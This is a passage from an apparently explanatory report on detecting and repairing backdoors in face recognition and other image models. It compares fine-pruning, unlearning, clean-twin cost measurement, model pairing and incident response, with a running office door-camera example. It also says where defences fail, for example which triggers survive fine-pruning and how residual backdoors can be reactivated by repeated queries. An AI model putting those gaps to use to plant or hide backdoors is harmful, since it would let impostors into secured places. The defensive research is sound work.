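| Patch optimised for the network | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint image laid over the picture | 100% | 14% | 91% | 89% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 100% | 1% | 1% | 88% |
| Pattern that differs from picture to picture | 99% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Each method failed completely or almost completely on at least one trigger. An operator who suspects a backdoor usually does not know the trigger, so they cannot tell which method would work. Fine-pruning left the backdoor fully intact when the trigger was a small patch, the same kind of trigger that a face extractor learned from one poisoned picture in 2,000. Accuracy only went from 93.8% to 93.7%, so an operator could not have detected the failure from it.

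Newer methods were not consistently better on the same patch. FT-SAM, which changes how fine-tuning searches for good weights, cut the attack's success rate to 3% and kept accuracy at 92.9%. FST, which pushes the final layer away from its compromised state, left the success rate at 100%. TSBD, which resets weights identified as suspicious, left it at 91% and reduced the model's accuracy to 29%.

The closest evidence for open-set recognition comes from person re-identification, in which software matches pedestrians between cameras by their whole appearance. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification* (2022) applied fine-pruning to such models. As fine-pruning deleted more neurons, attack success and normal accuracy fell in parallel, so at no stage was the backdoor gone while the model still worked well. This is only one attack on one kind of model, but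 it is a reason to doubt that the 2018 result carries over to open-set face recognition.

### Unlearning a trigger

Unlearning methods try to make a model forget something specific. Ideally, a model that unlearns a backdoor behaves as if it had never seen the poisoned pictures. Deleting those pictures and retraining from a clean base achieves this, but Öztürk and colleagues point out that the same approach does not make an open-set model forget a person. Unlearning is meant for cases where retraining is too expensive or no clean base exists.

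Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, found a surprisingly simple way to do it if the trigger is known. They first train the backdoored model further on pictures with the trigger, which makes the backdoor stronger. The change in each weight shows which way the backdoor lies, and they then move the weights in the opposite direction:

cleaned weight = w − α × (w′ − w)

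Here w is a weight in the backdoored model, w′ is the same weight after the extra training, and α sets the strength of the correction. If a weight of 0.50 rises to 0.58 and α is 1, the cleaned weight is 0.42.

The method was tested on CLIP, a widely used model that links pictures with text. With 2,000 trigger pictures and a 1,000-class test, it reduced the success rate of a patch from 93.6% to 2.0%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. On average across the tests, it removed 99% of the backdoor and kept 96% of the accuracy. A correction calculated on one dataset also worked on models trained on other data if they had the same type of backdoor.

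An operator may well know the trigger after an incident, because the door camera has a picture of the intruder wearing it. The operator could adapt the method to an open-set extractor by training the extractor to match photos of different people with the trigger, and then reversing the change. This adaptation is a guess, since Abdelraheem and colleagues did not test face models.

When the trigger is unknown, the method uses a substitute, found by searching for a pattern that produces the suspicious behaviour. With these substitutes, it kept over 90% of the accuracy and still outperformed other defences. The search is easier in a classifier, because software can take each possible answer in turn and look for a pattern that always produces it. An extractor has no list of answers to go through. Weight Surgery uses no trigger, so Zehavi and colleagues argue that defences built around triggers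 do not apply to it.

A low attack success rate after a repair does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which backdoors recovered quickly after a repair, or lay dormant until someone reactivated them. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) considers an attacker who can only send pictures to the repaired model and see its answers. The attacker can use those answers to find small changes to a picture that trigger what remains of the backdoor. This takes repeated queries, so it threatens a rented online service more than an office door that blocks further attempts after a few failures.

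### Measuring the cost with a clean twin

Every repair changes a model that otherwise works, so the operator needs to know how much it reduces the model's accuracy. The usual method is to test the suspect model before and after the repair. Xu and colleagues show that this can mislead, because the loss may come from the repair itself, which would have harmed any model, and because the result also depends on how well the suspect model worked to begin with.

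They therefore give the same treatment to a twin, a model trained in the same way but without the poison. (In the benchmark they used, the twin could contain up to ten poisoned pictures, too few to create a working backdoor.) The calculation is

cost of the treatment itself = twin's accuracy before − twin's accuracy after

Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the backdoored classifiers by 2.10 percentage points but that of their twins by only 0.13, so it was almost harmless to models without a backdoor. I-BAU, which repeatedly looks for disturbances that fool the model and trains it to resist them, lowered the twins' accuracy by 5.70 points, more than it lowered that of the backdoored models. Anyone who tested only the backdoored models would have wrongly blamed the backdoor for a loss that I-BAU causes even without one.

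Xu and colleagues warn against attributing the remaining 1.97 points for fine-tuning to removing the backdoor. The poisoned models started about two points below their twins, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that initial gap from the effect of removal.

A repair can look beneficial because the model was poorly trained to begin with. For three of the 16 attacks in the benchmark, a wrong setting made the models miss the final stage of training, in which the changes become smaller and accuracy settles. Fine-tuning then completed the training and raised accuracy. When Xu and colleagues corrected the setting for one of these attacks, the apparent gain of 1.84 points on the twin became a loss of 0.78.

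Repairing a model also does more harm when there is less clean data. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a never-poisoned model by 3.79 points when the repair used only 1% of the clean training data, and by 0.28 points when it used all of it. A company with few photos should therefore expect a larger drop than the published averages.

Average accuracy can also hide severe damage to a few classes. Song and colleagues repaired a classifier with 100 classes, cutting the attack success rate to 0.05% and raising overall accuracy by 0.72 percentage points. Yet in each of three repetitions, the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points. If the test classes are equal in size, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which small gains in other classes can easily offset. The backdoor in this example was one of the three affected by the wrong setting, so if the model came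 from the same benchmark, some of the overall gain may just come from completing unfinished training.

For a face system, the equivalent is a repair that barely changes the average but locks out particular employees. If a repair made the system reject half the attempts by one person in 1,000, the overall false non-match rate (FNMR) would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, repairs also harmed classes that the attacker had not targeted, and different repairs harmed different classes. The operator therefore cannot predict whom to check and has to compare everyone's results before and after the repair.

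Building a true twin requires knowing which pictures were poisoned, and an operator who knew that would delete them. Xu and colleagues offer a substitute, an independently trained clean model with the same design and training recipe. For treatments that give stable results, the substitute was off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. Anna's employer could make one by fine-tuning a signed original on carefully audited photos. But that clean model would do the same job as the suspect one, so the employer would usually do better to use it than to repair the suspect model.

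## Testing a retrained model and checking it in use

Suppose Anna's employer has fine-tuned its model on staff photos, and a test shows that it recognises people slightly better than before. The model may still have started to treat Anna and her colleague Ben as the same person.

### One pair in half a million

A test of 1,000 people covers 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs of different people. If someone has merged Anna with Ben, only one of those pairs is affected, so the false match rate (FMR) would rise by only two in a million even if the test compared every pair. At a threshold with an FMR of one in 100,000, a sound model produces about five false matches among these pairs on average. A sixth would not stand out, because chance alone produces six or more in about 38% of such tests.

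A standard benchmark is even less likely to reveal the merge, because it uses only a sample of the pairs. If it draws 3,000 of them at random, it has a 0.6% chance of including Anna and Ben. Search tests are not much better. If half the searches for Anna return Ben and half the searches for Ben return Anna, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. Zehavi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if accuracy on everyone except the targets hardly changes.

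### Comparing every pair before and after

The operator can find the merge by examining the pairs one by one instead of averaging them. For each pair of people, software works out the average score between their photos with the old model and with the new one, and then the difference:

change = average score after retraining − average score before

With five photos per person, this takes about 12.5 million comparisons per model, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

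Suppose the changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then the largest rise due to chance among 499,500 pairs would be about 0.23. If the score for Anna and Ben goes from 0.05 to 0.77, their rise of 0.72 puts them at the top of the list.

This list can miss two people who already looked alike. If their score rose from 0.60 to 0.77, the increase of 0.17 would be hard to tell from the chance changes. The operator also needs a second list, of all pairs that score above the threshold with the new model. At an FMR of one in 100,000 it would have about five entries, few enough for somebody to look at every pair of faces. The second list would also include any merge that was already in the old model, because it does not depend on the score having risen.

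Comparing each person's own photos with one another in the same way shows whom the new model no longer recognises. In the repair experiments by Song and colleagues, overall accuracy rose while accuracy for the worst-affected class fell by about 25 points. Unnervik and colleagues found backdoored face networks with high overall accuracy that no longer recognised the impostor or the victim in ordinary photos, so they measured accuracy for those two people separately. An operator does not know who the targets are, so it has to measure accuracy separately for each person.

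The people with the worst results need a second test, because even a sound model will do worse on some people by chance. Five photos of one person make ten pairs. If a sound model fails on 1% of such pairs and the failures are independent, about four people in 1,000 will have two or more failures. Retesting those people with new photos will show whether the problem persists.

### What the comparison misses

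If Ben is a burglar rather than a colleague, no pair in the staff test includes him. The employer can also compare its staff with a large public set of strangers, but that set probably doesn't include Ben's photos either.

The merge might still be detectable, because Weight Surgery also makes Ben's lookalikes resemble Anna. In a large set of strangers, several people might score as more similar to Anna after the edit, but only if the set contains people who look like Ben. This is an inference from the geometry of the edit.

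Testing with ordinary photos does not reveal a backdoor that needs a trigger. The operator can add glasses, hats and stickers to the test photos and check whether photos of different people with the same object match, but nobody can try every object. In the older classifier experiments, glasses other than the chosen pair did not activate the backdoor, so a test with the wrong glasses would have missed it.

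### Why the threshold has to be set again

Retraining changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer produces the same error rates. Suppose that scores between strangers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and that one pair in 100,000 scores above the threshold of 0.70. If retraining makes the curve 20% wider and the employer keeps the same threshold, about 19 pairs in 100,000 will be falsely matched.

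The people used to choose the new threshold must not appear in the training data. Fine-tuning teaches the model to separate photos of different employees, so two employees will usually score lower against each other than an employee and a stranger do. A threshold that seems strict when tested on employees may therefore be too loose to keep strangers out. The measured false non-match rate (FNMR) will also be too low, because the model has learned from these employees' faces. Leaving, say, 100 employees out of the fine-tuning gives a fairer estimate for people who join later.

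Retraining can also widen the gaps between demographic groups, especially if most of the staff belong to one group. The employer should measure the FMR for each group and choose a threshold strict enough for the group with the highest rate, as NIST requires for online login. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, added an evaluation of differences between groups to its test rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024), but made it optional.

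### How many comparisons are enough

A small test can easily produce no false matches even if the FMR is too high. *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology* (Iyer, 2015), a talk by a NIST statistician, explains a rule of thumb for choosing the size of a test, called the "rule of 3". If the true FMR is p, the chance that N independent comparisons produce no false match is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3 ÷ p. So after 300,000 independent comparisons without a false match, the operator can be 95% confident that the FMR is at most one in 100,000.

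The "rule of 30" is for measuring the rate instead of only limiting it. A test that is large enough to produce about 30 errors gives 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. Greater precision takes many more comparisons:

| Goal, for an FMR of one in 100,000 | False matches expected or allowed | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher (95% confidence) | 0 | 300,000 |
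| Measure it to within 30% (90% confidence) | 30 | 3 million |
| Measure it to within 20% (90% confidence) | 73 | 7.3 million |
| Measure it to within 10% (90% confidence) | 276 | 27.6 million |

The first goal is harder to reach than it looks. In 300,000 comparisons, a model with an FMR of exactly one in 100,000 would produce three false matches on average, and would produce none only 5% of the time. A model with an FMR of one in a million would produce none 74% of the time.

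These figures assume independent comparisons, and Iyer warns that the rule of 30 has no mathematical justification when a test reuses the same people. In a staff test, every employee appears in 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so having more pairs than the first goal requires does not show that the test is large enough. Making 300,000 pairs with no person in common would take 600,000 people.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, analyse how much precision this costs. For G people with the same number of photos each, the variance of the measured FMR is

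variance = 2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1))

V is the variance of the result for a single pair of people, and C measures how closely the results of two pairs that share a person vary together. The part that depends on V shrinks in proportion to the number of pairs, but the part that depends on C shrinks only in proportion to the number of people. With 1,000 people, the two parts are equal if C is one two-thousandth of V. A few employees who resemble many others might be enough to make C that large.

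Confidence intervals that ignore that comparisons share people are therefore often too narrow. In one simulation by Fogliato and colleagues, such intervals could have led a tester to conclude that one of two equally accurate algorithms was worse. An employer could make the same mistake when comparing a model before and after retraining. Fogliato and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, a standard method for small proportions, with the variance adjusted for shared people. Even these were sometimes too narrow on real police photos, possibly because pictures taken on the same day share a camera and lighting. Photos from an office door would have the same problem. The study covers only 1:1 comparison, not gallery searches.

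A company with 1,000 employees cannot establish an FMR of one in 100,000 for each demographic group using its own staff. A group of 100 people has only 4,950 pairs. Even if no pair matched and all the pairs were independent, the rule of 3 would exclude only rates above one in 1,650. The employer needs a much larger outside test set, preferably with pictures from cameras similar to its own.

### Two models that must agree

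An operator who tests a model before using it has to guess the trigger, but once the model is in use, the attacker shows the trigger to the camera. Model pairing, developed by Unnervik and colleagues, takes advantage of this by running two face models on every picture and raising an alarm if they disagree about the face.

The alternative is to look for the backdoor in the model's weights, of which FaceNet has about 24 million. In *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) compared the weights of suspect networks with those of clean ones. When the backdoor could spread over several layers, the best layer separated the two kinds of network with a score of 0.78, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other layers scored between 0.45 and 0.63.

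Two models' embeddings are not directly comparable, because each model arranges faces in its own way. The arrangements are related, however, and a fairly simple formula can approximately convert one into the other:

translated embedding = W × embedding from the first model + c

W is a table of numbers and c is a list of numbers. To find them, software gives both models the same ordinary photos and adjusts W and c until the translated embeddings match those from the second model, called the reference model, as closely as possible. This took about 13,000 photos without names and a few seconds on a consumer graphics card.

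In use, both models process the picture at the door, and the system calculates the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the reference embedding. If Ben shows his bare face, both models place him in the same region and the score is high. If he wears a trigger that makes one model place him near Anna, the other still places him near his own photos, so the score drops towards 0 and sets off the alarm.

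Unnervik and colleagues tested this with FaceNet networks and a ready-made model from InsightFace. They trained the FaceNet networks on nearly 500,000 photos, some with backdoors and some without. The InsightFace model had been trained on 42 million. They kept only networks that reached about 80% on four measures: overall accuracy, attack success, and recognition of the impostor and of the victim without the trigger. This left 23 networks with a large checkerboard trigger and six with a small square one.

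The table shows the share of triggered faces that raised no alarm, when the system wrongly flagged 1% or 5% of ordinary faces.

| Reference model | Translated model | Large trigger, 1% | Large trigger, 5% | Small trigger, 1% | Small trigger, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet | Clean FaceNet | 0.6% | 0.0% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Clean FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 1.5% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
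| Backdoored FaceNet | InsightFace | 36.6% | 1.9% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| InsightFace | Backdoored FaceNet | 49.3% | 12.8% | 32.4% | 6.6% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | FaceNet with another backdoor | 31.2% | 2.0% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

When set to raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary faces, the method missed 4% of triggered faces on average. It missed 22% at the 1% setting and well over half at 0.1%. The best results came from two FaceNets trained on the same photos, which tend to agree closely on ordinary faces. But an operator would want to pair models from different suppliers, and those pairs missed between a third and a half of triggered faces at the 1% setting.

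The last row is encouraging because it means the method can work even when neither model is clean. The attack escapes detection only if both models contain the same backdoor, with the same trigger and the same two people. That is unlikely if the models have separate origins, but fine-tuning both on the same staff photos could give them the same backdoor if those photos were poisoned. The employer should therefore leave the second model as its supplier delivered it. This reasoning is based on how the method works, not on an experiment.

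Weak backdoors that did not move the impostor's embedding all the way to the victim's may explain many of the missed faces. Unnervik and colleagues suspect that a more effective backdoor would be easier to detect, but they have not confirmed this. They added the triggers to image files, so the figures do not cover printed patterns in front of a camera.

Running two models roughly doubles the computation for each face. False alarms could be a bigger problem. If 1,000 employees enter twice a day, the 5% setting produces about 100 false alarms a day and the 1% setting about 20. That is tolerable if an alarm only means the employee has to use a card, but not if a guard has to investigate each one. Unusual objects can cause more false alarms. When neither model had a backdoor, the 5% setting still flagged 13% to 31% of faces with a trigger pattern on them, probably because the pattern affected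 the two models differently.

An alarm gives investigators two identities to look into and the picture that probably contains the trigger, but it does not show which model is at fault. A long period without alarms proves little, because the attacker may not have used the backdoor yet.

### Would pairing catch merged identities?

Unnervik and colleagues did not test model pairing on Weight Surgery, so we can only reason from the geometry, which suggests that the result depends on which model serves as the reference.

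If the edited model is the reference, the check can miss the attack. The merge and the translation W are both linear, so fitting W to make the clean model's embeddings resemble the edited ones can reproduce the merge. The clean model distinguishes Ben from Anna, but W then maps both to the same place, and the translated embeddings agree with the edited model's.

If the clean model is the reference instead, the translation cannot restore the direction that the edit removed, so it will probably place both people halfway between their true positions, about 45 degrees from each. Ben's score would then be about 0.71 times its usual value. Whether that sets off the alarm depends on how much the scores for ordinary faces vary.

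The disagreement should be much clearer if each model compares the new picture with Anna's enrolled photo in its own space, without translation. The door would open only if both models returned a match. The edited model would give Ben a score of around 0.77, and the clean one would give him a score near 0. The employer would need separate templates and a separate threshold for each model, and either model could wrongly reject an honest employee. Requiring both matches would not stop an identical twin, and it might not stop FIBA, whose pattern works on unaltered models.

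### Checks built for classifiers

Other methods need only one model, but researchers developed most of them for classifiers. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, measures how far a picture's features lie from the average of clean pictures:

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the picture's list of features, μ is the average list, and Σ describes how the features normally vary. The formula gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean pictures vary little. If the distance is too large, the method replaces the features with a neutral average, so the classifier no longer gives the attacker's answer.

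In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the check flagged 93% of triggered pictures and about 10% of clean ones. It did worst when the trigger was a slight warping of the picture, catching 72%. The replacement step cut the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 7.1%, but accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%. The method worked well on six of eight network designs, but on the other two the check caught only 27% and 10% of triggered pictures.

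The distance formula needs only clean pictures, so it could work on an open-set extractor. The replacement step could not, because it uses the average of all classes except the attacker's target, and an extractor has no list of classes. A door system could refuse flagged faces instead. This might also help against an attacker who prepares for the method. When Yu trained backdoors to keep triggered pictures close to the clean average, the replacement step failed completely, but the check still flagged 97% of the pictures. The figures may well differ on faces, and a 10% false alarm rate would mean 200 false alarms a day in the office example.

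The distance check would probably miss merged identities, because Ben's embedding would be in the same region as a genuine employee's. The method in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) is even harder to apply to open-set systems, because it needs a small set of clean pictures for every class and a classifier's output for each.

Another approach inspects the picture rather than the face model's features. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) had five models that process both images and text vote on whether a face picture contained a trigger, then removed the trigger with calculated noise. They report 100% success on three datasets with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. A company whose staff wear glasses, hats and make-up would still need to measure false alarms on its own cameras. The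 vote would not help against Weight Surgery, because the impostor in that attack shows a bare face.

### Putting a new model into service

The measures differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Measure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Measuring accuracy for each person | Experiments in which averages hid large losses |
| Confidence intervals adjusted for shared people | Simulations and tests on police photos |
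| Model pairing against triggers | Experiments on two face models with edited image files |
| Distance check on features | Experiments on classifiers |
| Listing pairs whose scores jumped | Inference from the measured effects of merging |
| Requiring two models to match separately | Inference |
| Supervised enrolment | Inference from how the insider attacks work |
| Re-enrolment, version records, rollback and a response plan | Engineering judgement |

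Re-enrolment is necessary because embeddings from two versions of a model cannot be compared reliably. Suppose retraining moves the embedding of Anna's enrolled photo by 30 degrees, in a direction unrelated to how her photos vary from day to day. A new photo that would have scored 0.77 before retraining would score about 0.77 × cos 30° = 0.67 against her old template, and a system with a threshold of 0.70 would reject her. An employer might respond by lowering the threshold instead of re-enrolling her, which would let in more strangers.

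The employer can recompute all the templates overnight if it still has the enrolment photos, but many systems do not keep them. *DiffMI* (2025), a study of attacks that reconstruct faces from embeddings, describes keeping embeddings and discarding the images as a realistic practice. Without the photos, staff have to come in for new ones, which at least lets a supervisor check each face for patterns and each name for mistakes. Translating the old templates with a formula like the one in model pairing would be quicker, but it is only approximate and could carry a fault in the old model into the new gallery.

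For each version, the employer should keep the model files and their hashes, the threshold, the templates, the test results and a list of the training photos. Every entry in the door log should name the version that produced it, so that investigators can later work out which model confused two people.

Before the switch, the new version can run alongside the old one for a few weeks without controlling the door. Staff can then review every case in which only one version would have opened the door. If something goes wrong after the switch, the employer has to restore the old model, its templates and its threshold together, because the old model cannot use templates from the new one. The employer should rehearse this before an emergency. It also needs cards or keys for any period when it trusts neither version.

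### When someone reports a false match

One false match does not prove tampering, because at a false match rate of one in 100,000, a stranger has about a 1% chance of matching at least one of 1,000 employees. But any report of a false match should trigger a fixed procedure, because systems may soon overwrite the evidence.

After suspending face access for the person whose name appeared, the employer should save the picture, the log and the model files. It can then compare the picture with the enrolled photo using the current model, the previous version and an independent model from another supplier.

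| Current version | Previous version | Independent model | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Match | A lookalike, a wrong enrolment photo or an image of the victim | Check the enrolment photo and the camera picture |
| Match | No match | No match | The retraining, or a later change to the model | Restore the previous version |
| Match | Match | No match | A fault in the base model, or a model that is simply less accurate | Replace the base model |
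| No match | No match | No match | A changed template, threshold or log entry | Check who had access to the database |

The third row shows a case where rollback may not help. If the downloaded model already contained the merge or the backdoor, every version fine-tuned from it may contain the same fault, including last month's version.

If the cause is in the model, the employer should compare the stranger's picture with the whole gallery, because the model may also mistake the stranger for other employees. It should then check every entry logged under the victim's name since that version of the model went into service, compare the saved pictures, and correct the log before anyone uses it as evidence against the victim. The employer should also tell the supplier, because other customers may be using the same model.
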